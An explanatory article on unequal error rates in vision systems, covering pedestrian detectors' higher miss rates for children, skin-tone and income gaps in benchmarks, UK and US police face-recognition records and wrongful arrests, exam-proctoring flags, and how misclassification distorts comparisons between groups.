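Li and colleagues tested eight neural-network detectors on four sets of driving photos. They labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults, all at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, and counted a person as detected if the detector's box overlapped the labelled box by at least 50%. On average, the miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet, one of the least accurate, missed 44% and 61%. The gaps are similar in percentage points, but Faster R-CNN was five times as likely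 to miss a child as an adult, while PRNet was only 1.4 times as likely.

With 591 children, chance can't explain gaps this large. The researchers repeated the comparison with random samples of the adults, as small as a fifth of the original number, and the gap hardly changed. This was expected, because random sampling shouldn't change the adults' miss rate much, and it doesn't show whether these children were typical. The consistency of the result is better evidence. In the first version of the study, children had the higher miss rate with every detector in every set of photos, and 30 of the 32 differences were statistically significant.

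Size is probably a major cause of the gap between children and adults. Children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and the people the detectors missed also had smaller boxes. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would show how much of the gap remains. Brandão suggests that detectors may also miss children because children run, bend and sit more than adults and are rare in training photos.

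Miss rates were higher for all groups in the dark, and the age gap grew from 22 percentage points by day to 25 at night. Li and colleagues also found that detectors missed women more often than men in poor light. In the first version of the paper, the miss rates for women and men were almost identical by day, at about 20%, but rose to 40% for women and 37% for men at night.

The average gap in miss rates between age groups was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. The study suggests that rain may reduce age bias, because three of the detectors no longer showed a significant gap in wet weather. But those gaps probably lost their significance because the sample was so small. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 children.

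### A skin-tone result that changed

The first preprint of this study, in August 2023, found that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians at a rate 7.5 percentage points higher than lighter-skinned ones. News sites reported the finding. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on it, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), which includes the headline "Driverless cars worse at detecting kids, dark-skinned individuals on street".

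The later version, which the researchers published in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer supports that claim about skin tone:

| Average gap in miss rates | First preprint | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original skin-tone gap. Their miss rates were 31 and 28 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, while the average gap for the other six detectors was 0.2 points. Both had the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%. In the later version, their miss rates for this group are about 5% or lower at every level of image contrast, and their miss rates for all adults are also much lower. An error in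 processing the first results would explain this pattern. In some of the remaining differences, lighter-skinned people were missed more often. In dry weather, for example, RetinaNet missed 6.6% of lighter-skinned people and 3.8% of darker-skinned people.

Both studies used skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues and the same 3,513 people from the BDD100K training set. Both found that detectors performed about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians at 50% overlap, but these results are not independent because they come from the same sample.

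### People in everyday photos

Researchers have also tested detectors on photos taken for other purposes. *FACET*, a benchmark from Meta, has 32,000 photos showing 50,000 people. Labellers from six countries marked each person's skin tone, apparent age and gender, hair and lighting, along with one of 52 roles, such as nurse or guitarist. The Meta team ran a version of Faster R-CNN on the photos and measured its recall for each tone on the Monk scale, where 1 is the lightest and 10 the darkest:

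| Monk tone | Recall at 50% overlap | Recall at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 80.4% |

At 50% overlap, the detector missed 1.6% of people with the lightest skin tone and 3.5% of those with the darkest. Nearly all of that rise came at tones 9 and 10. As in the pedestrian test, the gap in percentage points was wider at 75% overlap. The gap also varied with hair. Among bald people, recall at 75% overlap was 87.8% for the three lightest tones and 77.5% for the three darkest, but among people with straight hair, recall was slightly higher for the darkest tones.

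Gaps were much larger when a model had to find people in a particular role. Detic, a detector that looks for whatever the user names, found 55% of backpackers who looked under 25 and 35% of those who looked over 65. It found 27% of trumpeters in the younger group and 46% in the older group. Some gaps matched stereotypes. CLIP, which matches images with text, recognised nurses 13 percentage points more often when they looked female. The team reported the roles with the largest gaps, so these figures aren't typical of all 52 roles.

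Sony AI took a different approach and paid people to submit photos of themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe the result, called FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Everyone in it agreed to this use, and they reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin type. About 45% of the images come from Africa. The researchers tested existing models on eight tasks, including these:

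| Task | Who had worse results | What the researchers linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | People with lighter skin | Partly hidden bodies |
| Finding faces | People who use "he" | Baldness, for one detector |
| Matching faces | People who use "she" | More varied hairstyles |
| Labelling the parts of a face | Older people | Grey or white facial hair |

The result for finding people is the opposite of *FACET*'s. To look for an explanation, *FHIBE* modelled which features of a photo went with errors. For Faster R-CNN, one such feature was how many of 33 marked points on the body, such as feet and eyes, were visible. Among photos with many visible points, accuracy did not differ significantly between skin tones. The original gap may therefore have come from how people posed and what stood in front of them. But this comparison used fewer photos, so it could have missed a small difference.

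Neither collection can isolate the effect of skin tone on detection, because the photos also differ in place, camera and pose. Other researchers have begun to examine such factors directly. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses *FACET*'s labels for both skin tone and lighting to study detection in bad weather, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses pedestrian detectors by pose and by how much of the body is hidden.

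Xiang and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, which process images and text together. CLIP was more likely to label a scene as rural if it showed someone of African or Asian ancestry. The photos of these people may really have been rural more often, so the researchers also tested whether CLIP could tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones with the person hidden. Hiding the person made CLIP better at recognising indoor scenes, especially when that person had African ancestry. The background hadn't changed, so the person's presence must have made CLIP less accurate. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, sometimes gave answers such as "drug dealer" when asked for someone's occupation. Both models are several generations behind today's leading chatbots, which may behave differently.

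### Household objects

Detectors can also perform unequally on photos with no people in them. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of everyday items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a model trained on public data. The systems named what was in each photo without drawing boxes. An answer was correct if a human judge thought any of the system's top five labels matched the item.

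All six systems did worse on photos from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with more than $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. It was about 15 points lower for photos from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. The photos came from 264 homes in 54 countries, an average of about five homes per country, so the figures for single countries are rough.

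Some items look different in different places. All five commercial services labelled a bar of soap in a photo from Nepal as food. A photo from a richer British home showed liquid soap by a sink, and some services suggested a soap dispenser or bathroom accessory. Items also appear in unfamiliar surroundings, as when toothbrushes are kept in homes with no bathroom.

Training photos help explain these failures. Developers have often collected them by searching the web for English words, which favours places where people tag their photos in English. When DeVries and colleagues searched a photo site for the same things in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures. According to estimates that Xiang and colleagues quote, about 89% of the photos in COCO come from high-income countries and 3% from Africa.

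Some of the gap may come from how the photos are labelled. Dollar Street sometimes labels an item by its purpose, so a picture filed under "refrigerator" may show pots that a family uses to keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answered "mat" would be right about the object but could be marked wrong. The project added a second label for what each photo shows and a description of what the item is for, which would allow a fairer test of current vision-language models. The 2019 test also used only judges who lived in the United States, though the researchers thought this made little difference.

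*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) looks for causes in the photos. Labellers compared 14,000 Dollar Street images with typical pictures of the same item and recorded differences in pose, size, style and how much of the item was hidden.

Income and country could affect how well a detector finds people, because clothes, vehicles, street furniture and the loads people carry vary from place to place, and a detector may miss more people in settings unlike those in its training images. The pedestrian tests can't show whether this happens, because BDD100K covers only American cities and EuroCity Persons, which supplied two of the four sets in the study by Li and colleagues, covers only European ones. Anyone who uses a detector to count things in street images could mistake a higher miss rate in poor districts for a real difference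 between districts.

### Missing labels and complete vehicles

Labellers often can't tell what group a pedestrian belongs to. *InsightBoard* (2026), which describes a tool for checking detectors for bias, used 10,344 skin-tone labels from BDD100K, of which 64% were "unknown", 28% light and 8% dark. In *FACET*, labellers couldn't determine skin tone for 37% of people. Distance and low light make people harder both to label and to detect, so a test that excludes everyone without a label also excludes many of the people a detector is most likely to miss. If low light makes darker-skinned people harder to detect than lighter-skinned people, the test will understate the miss rate for darker-skinned people.

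A larger limit is that all these studies tested detectors on single photos. A car's camera records the same pedestrian many times as the car approaches, and the car may also carry radar or lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and lasers. Brandão expected both factors to make accident rates differ from the gaps measured in photos, but warned that lidar data could have its own biases.

Repeated views make a car less likely to miss somebody altogether, but they can increase the ratio between groups' miss rates. Suppose a detector misses 5% of adults and 26% of children in each frame, as Faster R-CNN roughly did, and that errors in different frames are independent. The chance of missing someone in three consecutive frames is then about 0.01% for an adult and 1.8% for a child. Both risks are much lower than with one frame, but the ratio between them has grown from about 5 to about 140.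 In practice the errors aren't independent, because a child who is small, crouching or behind a parked car in one frame will often still be so in the next. Extra frames would then help less, and the real risk for each group would depend on how long such conditions last and how quickly the car can stop.

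## Records from systems in use

Police forces and companies that use face recognition keep records of what it does, and these cover far more people than any trial. London's police cameras scan about three million faces a year, while the National Physical Laboratory's street test had about 400 volunteers. But nobody knows who walks past a camera in daily use, as the testers did, so the records mostly list the matches the system returned.

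### What an alert log contains

London's police publish a line of figures for each deployment of their live cameras. These are the first four entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), all at a threshold of 0.64:

| Place | Watchlist | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Faces seen (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilford | 16,843 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 18,285 |
| Harrow | 16,834 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 15,810 |
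| Harlesden | 16,846 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5,940 |
| Hammersmith | 16,844 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 20,955 |

The police can't log misses, because they don't know who on the watchlist walked past undetected. Suppose all 33 alerts were correct. If the system found 89% of the people on the watchlist who passed, as NEC's software did in the laboratory's test, it missed about four. If it found 51%, as the Essex system did in Chelmsford, it missed about 32. The log would be the same in both cases, even if most of the missed people belonged to one ethnic group.

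The log also has no column for ethnicity, so readers can't work out a false positive rate for any group. Even the count of false alerts depends on officers finding out that an alert was wrong. The log lists one of the eight alerts in Hammersmith as true but "unconfirmed".

### London's ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gives some of this missing information. The cameras led to 962 arrests in that time, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025) reports ten false alerts from 3.1 million faces, or about one in 310,000. Hardly anyone who passes a camera is on the watchlist, so this rate is close to the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

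POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077, so about 0.5% of alerts were wrong. People call this the "false alert rate", but they also use that term for the share of scanned faces that wrongly trigger an alert, which is less than a thousandth as large. South West Londoner uses the first meaning when it reports that the rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The share of alerts that are wrong can fall without any improvement in the software, for example if more people on the watchlist walk past.

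Ten errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 650,000 to one in 170,000. Police in Western Australia had nine incorrect alerts from 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Their error rate was twice London's, but chance could explain the difference, and a longer watchlist or a lower threshold would also raise the rate.

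Eight of London's ten false alerts involved people from ethnic minorities, but accounts differ on which minorities. The Telegraph describes the eight as "black or ethnic minorities". The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, which quotes the force's report, and South West Londoner both say they were from black ethnic backgrounds. The difference matters because black people make up a much smaller share of London's population than ethnic minorities as a whole.

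If the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance that eight or more of ten false alerts would involve a particular group depends on that group's share of the people scanned:

| Group's share of people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

At the 2021 census, about 46% of Londoners were Asian, black, mixed or from another non-white group, and 13.5% were black. If the eight were from any of these minorities, chance is a possible explanation, especially if the cameras were in areas with large minority populations. If all eight were black, chance is a poor explanation unless black people were heavily overrepresented in the crowds.

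The force said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. By the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, eight of ten false alerts being for Black people is significant unless their expected share is at least 44%. For the force to be right, Black people's share of those scanned must have been more than three times their share of London's population, or the force must have compared the eight with something other than the crowd. The test also assumes that the ten errors were unrelated. In the laboratory's test of Corsight's software, one woman accounted for five of seven false alerts. If one person set off several of the London alerts, the evidence of a difference between groups is weaker.

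The watchlist could also have raised the expected share, since false matches are most common within a group. Suppose 40% of the crowd and 60% of the watchlist are black, everyone else forms a single group, and false matches occur only within groups, at the same rate in both. Of all possible pairs between the crowd and the watchlist, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 would then be between black people and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 between other people, so half the false alerts would involve black people. The chance of eight or more out of ten would rise from 1.2% to 5.5%, even though the program's false match rate was the same for both groups.

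South West Londoner reports that the force attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts to its use of the cameras at crime hotspots. That could explain why the cameras scan more black people, but not why each black person scanned would face a higher risk of an alert, unless black people also make up a larger share of the watchlists than of the crowds.

Officers discarded four of the ten false alerts before approaching anyone. In the other six cases they spoke to the person for less than five minutes and arrested nobody. In an earlier case, officers held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson brought a legal challenge, and the force has since won a judicial review of its use of the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over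 use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a slightly later count of 12 false alerts in a year.

### The national database and the reversed threshold

British police also search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database for people seen in CCTV footage, phone videos and other images. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator must check the results, then an investigating officer must check them again and look for other evidence.

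In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's tests that the database's Cognitec software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and those aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced these differences, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about losing leads. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained the council's documents, report that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. According to the documents, "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

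The forces treated this fall as a loss of effectiveness, but the lost matches include both correct and incorrect ones. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in the laboratory's test lost about one correct match in twelve, whereas the number of police searches returning possible matches fell by three-quarters. Most of those lost searches may have returned only the wrong people, which is plausible when each search covers 19 million photos. Or blurred CCTV stills may have given correct matches scores below the new threshold. The new threshold may also have been stricter than 0.9; the Home Office and the council would not say which threshold they were using when the story was published. To find out how many of the lost matches were correct, the police would have to follow up a sample of them.

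More recent figures have the same weakness. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article on the police inspectorate's findings, says British police made 291,341 searches of stored photos in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that Police Scotland had 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. A positive match is presumably one that a person accepted, so the two percentages measure different things. Computer Weekly reports that Police Scotland's records contain too little information to judge whether the searches are reliable or fair.

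The case for a low threshold depends on officers rejecting the wrong matches. The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, found that these checks sometimes failed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian story, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR stands for retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photos.) Some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiry, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred photos and photos with several faces, making the results less reliable. The inspectors said the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

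These findings show that human review was not a dependable safeguard. They don't establish how many wrong matches reviewers missed, or whether they missed more for some groups. CaraComp adds that the police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had first heard of the bias the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs. Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a March letter to the Home Secretary from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, cited alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, including an Asian man arrested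 for a burglary 100 miles away. The committee asked how the Home Office tracked such arrests and how many there had been. It also asked whether forces were still using the old software, and whether they could run its replacement at settings where the bias was significant.

### Who gets scanned

Even a program with equal error rates can produce unequal numbers of false matches if the police use it more on one group. Officers in South Wales can photograph a person with a smartphone and search for the face in police databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, and that 24% of them were from ethnic minorities. These groups make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there.

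Officers scanned people from ethnic minorities about four times as often as white people relative to population, and about 2.6 times as often relative to arrests, though arrests may reflect unequal policing. If the software had the same false positive rate for everyone, people from ethnic minorities would still be about four times as likely as white people to be falsely matched. If the rate were also twice as high for them, they would be about eight times as likely. Human review leaves this ratio unchanged if officers catch the same share of false matches in every group, and raises it if they catch a smaller share for people from ethnic minorities.

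From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods with disproportionately large non-white populations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, staff confronted customers because of bad matches, told some to leave, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The company had trained its staff poorly and used low-quality photos. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later banned it from using the technology in its shops for five years. The commission found that false positive rates were higher in shops serving mainly black and Asian communities, and that the company did not have adequate safeguards in place before it began using the system.

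This is better evidence of unequal errors than a count of complaints, because it compares rates. But the rates are for shops rather than people, so they don't show the cause. The software may have been worse at distinguishing black and Asian faces, or those shops may have had poorer photos or longer watchlists. Customers in those neighbourhoods faced a higher risk whatever the cause, but a better matching program might not have removed it.

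### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition as of March 2026, mostly of black people. CBS News put the number at more than a dozen three months later. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, and took two years to clear his name. The police had searched with a grainy photo of a man whose hood partly hid his face. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

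These cases show that false matches can do serious harm, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A case enters the list only if the person learns that the police used face recognition, establishes their innocence and attracts attention. Some people may never learn about the search, and others may still be fighting the charge, as Gatlin was for two years.

The number of searches is also unknown. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and about a tenth of American police departments have the technology. The nine known cases come from across the country and from different years, so dividing them by New York's arrests would not give a meaningful rate.

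The racial make-up of the list also can't show how much of the problem lies in the software. Most of the known victims are black, which fits the higher false positive rates that tests have found for black people with many programs. But a program with equal error rates could lead to the same pattern if police searched for black suspects more often, if black people were overrepresented in the galleries, or if officers were more willing to arrest a black person on a weak match.

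In each of these cases a person had to act on the match, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that adding a human check is not enough. The software is often better than people at comparing faces, and it tends to fail on difficult photos, where the reviewer is likely to fail too. Later checks may also repeat the first mistake. A program that searches millions of photos can find an innocent man who looks very like the suspect, and a witness who then sees his picture may pick him for the same reason. In some cases, suggestive remarks by police prompted witnesses to confirm the match. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face is a much stronger check, such as where the person was at the time or, in Woodruff's case, the fact that she was visibly pregnant.

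### Exam monitoring

Universities use software that monitors students by webcam during online exams and flags possible cheating for an instructor to review. *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) compared these flags across groups of students. The software was more likely to flag black students and students with darker skin. Flag rates for women and men did not differ significantly overall, but women with the darkest skin were flagged far more often than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex.

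The study measured how often the software flagged students. A flag is a false positive only if the student was not cheating, and the software's records don't establish that. However, assuming a rate of cheating makes it possible to calculate a lower limit on the false positive rate. Suppose 5% of students in each of two groups cheat, and the software flags 30% of one group and 10% of the other. Even if the software catches every cheat in the first group, it also flags 25 of every 95 honest students, so the false positive rate is at least 26%. In the second group, the rate is between 5%, if the software catches every cheat, and 11%, if it catches none. If the assumption about cheating is right, the groups' false positive rates must differ.

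## How unequal errors distort a comparison between groups

The number of students that exam software flags can differ from the number who cheated, because the software flags some honest students and misses some who cheated. The same problem arises whenever researchers use a detector to measure something, such as how often women and men smile in photos or how many pedestrians there are in rich and poor districts. If the detector's error rates differ between the groups, the true difference may be larger or smaller than the measured one, or it may be zero or in the opposite direction.

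### The share a detector flags

Let p be the prevalence in one group, meaning the true share of its photos that have the feature. Among those photos, the share that the detector flags is its true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the false negative rate. Among the remaining photos, which make up 1 − p of the total, the share that it flags is its false positive rate (FPR). The share of all the group's photos that it flags is therefore

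q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Here it is applied to two groups, A and B, in four invented cases:

| | Prevalence (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Share flagged (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | 10%, 10% | 90%, 90% | 2%, 5% | 10.8%, 13.5% |
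| False gap, rare feature | 1%, 1% | 90%, 90% | 2%, 5% | 2.9%, 5.9% |
| Hidden gap | 10%, 12% | 90%, 75% | 2%, 2% | 10.8%, 10.8% |
| Reversed gap | 10%, 12% | 90%, 60% | 2%, 2% | 10.8%, 9.0% |

In the first case, correct flags make up 9% of the photos in both groups. False positives add 1.8% in A and 4.5% in B, so the feature looks a quarter more common in B, although it is equally common in both groups. When the feature is rare, correct flags fall to 0.9% of the photos while false positives rise slightly, so the feature looks twice as common in B.

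In the third case, the feature is more common in B than in A, but the detector misses more of it in B, so the measured rates are almost equal. If the detector missed even more of it in B, the feature would appear less common there than in A.

Which error rate matters more depends on the prevalence, p. Raising the false positive rate (FPR) by one percentage point adds 1 − p points to the share flagged, and raising the true positive rate (TPR) by one point adds p points. At a prevalence of 1%, a one-point difference in FPR therefore has the same effect as a 99-point difference in TPR. Comparing how often something rare appears in two groups requires very precise estimates of their FPRs.

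When the things being counted are common, misses can distort a comparison more than false detections. In the pedestrian tests, the detector Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. If 1,000 adults and 100 children walked down a street, it would count about 950 adults and 74 children, so children would seem to be 7.2% of the pedestrians instead of 9.1%.

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) used real data to examine how reporting delays affect measured health gaps between groups. For diabetes, 52% of the errors exaggerated a gap, 41% shrank it and 7% reversed it. For electrocardiograms, 14% of the errors reversed the gap.

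### Accurate classifiers that miscount

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested how well software counts women among computer-generated faces. People labelled about 9,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2 and judged 64.2% of them to be women. The researchers also ran four classifiers on the faces. The most accurate, which correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in real photos, put the share of women at 61.0%. The least accurate, which correctly labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men in real photos, put it at 53.2%.

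The formula predicts 61.4% and 54.3%, close to the classifiers' results. Both classifiers undercounted women because they mislabelled more women as men than men as women. A researcher who relied on the weaker classifier would think the generator was nearly balanced.

### Equal error rates shrink a gap

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one share from the other gives

q_B − q_A = (TPR − FPR) × (p_B − p_A)

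As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, the measured gap has the right direction, but it is smaller than the true gap unless the detector is perfect. Statisticians call this attenuation. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, prevalences of 10% and 20% appear as 10.8% and 19.6%, so the measured gap is 88% of the true gap. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, they appear as 15% and 20%, so the measured gap is only half the true gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many photos.

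Teo and colleagues used the program CLIP to count women in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked for the face of "an individual", 18.6% of the pictures showed women, and when they asked for "a person", 54.8% did, a true gap of 36.2 points. CLIP's counts gave 20.3% and 55.6%, a measured gap of 35.3 points. On real photos, CLIP had a TPR of 99.8% and an FPR of 2.5%, so the formula predicts a measured gap of 35.2 points.

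If the detector's true positive rate equals its false positive rate, it flags the same share at any prevalence, so the gap disappears. If the true positive rate is lower, the gap reverses.

Ratios shrink too, because of false positives. In the two examples with prevalences of 10% and 20%, the true ratio of 2 becomes 1.8 in one and 1.3 in the other. Without false positives, q is TPR × p, and the ratio is right even if the detector misses most cases, provided it misses the same share in both groups. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) uses a similar argument for a crime that often goes unreported. Estimates of its prevalence can be far too low, but the ratio between two groups is still right if both estimates are too low by the same factor.

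Epidemiologists call errors non-differential when they occur at the same rates in every group. Even random errors can exaggerate an effect in a regression with several variables, and systematic errors can distort it in any direction. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call it a misconception that misclassification can only weaken a finding. Attenuation, the shrinking of a measured effect by errors, has encouraged this belief.

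### Changes over time

A comparison over time within one group shows the right direction of change if the group's error rates stay constant and its TPR exceeds its FPR, even if those rates differ from other groups' rates. Under these conditions, the share flagged changes by (TPR − FPR) times the change in prevalence.

Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 14% in both groups of the false-gap example. The share flagged rises from 10.8% to 14.3% in A and from 13.5% to 16.9% in B. The feature still wrongly appears more common in B, but the detector correctly shows a rise in each group.

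The sizes of the changes are harder to compare. If the FPR is 2% in both groups but the TPR is 90% in A and 52% in B, a true four-point rise in both groups appears as 3.5 points in A and 2 points in B. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature is spreading faster in A.

Error rates may also change over time, for example after a software update, a lowering of the threshold or a change of camera. If the FPR rises from 2% to 4% while prevalence falls from 10% to 9%, the share flagged rises from 10.8% to 11.7%. Running one version of the program on both old and new photos removes the effect of updates, but not the effect of changes in the photos. If more of the new photos were taken at night, for example, the program may miss more cases.

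This reasoning partly answers a criticism that Teo and colleagues make of earlier research. Three papers, one of them their own, had reported making image generators fairer by 0.3% to 2.4%, which is less than the 5% relative error of the best classifier on StyleGAN2's faces. But if a classifier has the same error rates on the old and new generators, its results still show correctly whether the share of women rose or fell. The criticism is stronger if one generator's faces are harder to classify. It is also stronger if the goal is an even split, because when the best classifier labels 50% of faces as women, the true share is about 52%.

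### Why equal accuracy or precision is not enough

A detector can be equally accurate for two groups and still create a false gap. Accuracy depends on the total number of errors, but false positives raise the share flagged and misses lower it. Suppose prevalence is 10% in both groups, and the detector is right about 97.2% of the photos in each:

| | TPR | FPR | Misses, as a share of all photos | False positives, as a share of all photos | Share flagged |
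|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Group B | 72% | 0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Even a highly accurate classifier can produce misleading results if its errors are unequal across groups. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied a program that detects toxic online comments, using 448,000 comments that people had also labelled. The program was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In an analysis that took such disclosure into account, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to the program's labels, but the human labels showed no such relationship.

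Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which equals TPR × prevalence ÷ the share of the group flagged. If precision is equal, false positives make up the same proportion of each group's flags, but the detector can still miss a larger share of true cases in one group. For example, if prevalence is 10% and precision is 80% in both groups, a detector with a TPR of 90% in A and 60% in B will flag 11.25% of A and 7.5% of B.

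Precision also depends on prevalence, so it can differ between groups that have the same error rates. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, precision is 83% when prevalence is 10%, but 31% when prevalence is 1%. If two groups have the same precision and TPR, the ratio of their flagged shares equals the ratio of their prevalences.

### When software also assigns the groups

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows who belongs to which group. With photos from the web, the researcher may have to use software to guess people's sex, or infer race from a name or neighbourhood. Errors in these labels mix the groups together.

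Errors in labelling people's gender shrink the measured gap between women and men if they are unrelated to the feature being measured. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men in a set of photos are smiling. If 90% of the people labelled women are women, and 80% of those labelled men are men, the measured shares are 58% and 44%. The measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. The ratio of the two gaps, 0.7, is the sum of the two labels' precisions (0.9 and 0.8) minus one.

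The distortion is worse for small groups. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of people in a minority and 95% of everyone else, and the minority makes up 5% of the population. Only half the people it assigns to the minority belong there, so the measured gap between the groups is about half the true gap.

Assigning people to their most likely group can also undercount minorities. If a thousand people each have a 40% chance of being black and a 60% chance of being white, this rule labels all of them white. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) found that such labels undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this and the labelling rule for the other 11.9.

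Using the probabilities themselves avoids that rule, but it doesn't remove the mixing. Sharma (2026), an employee of the lending company Upstart, sets out the effect in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. If a true share p of some set of people belongs to a group, the average estimated probability is

μ₁ × p + μ₀ × (1 − p)

where μ₁ is the average probability given to members of the group and μ₀ the average given to everyone else. This is the formula for the share flagged, with μ₁ and μ₀ in place of the TPR and FPR. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, a set of people of whom 95% belong to the group appears to be 86% members, and one with 5% appears to have 14%.

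The formula assumes that μ₁ and μ₀ don't vary with the feature under study. This assumption fails if, for example, a program uses addresses to estimate race and a researcher then uses those estimates to compare the racial make-up of postal districts. Hair length could cause the same problem in photos. IBM's program for guessing sex correctly classified darker-skinned women less often when their hair was short, so its labels would be unreliable for studying how many women have short hair.

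### How label errors can enlarge a gap

US regulators have used people's surnames and addresses to estimate their race when checking lenders for discrimination. Their analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, but critics found that the method seemed to exaggerate racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen.

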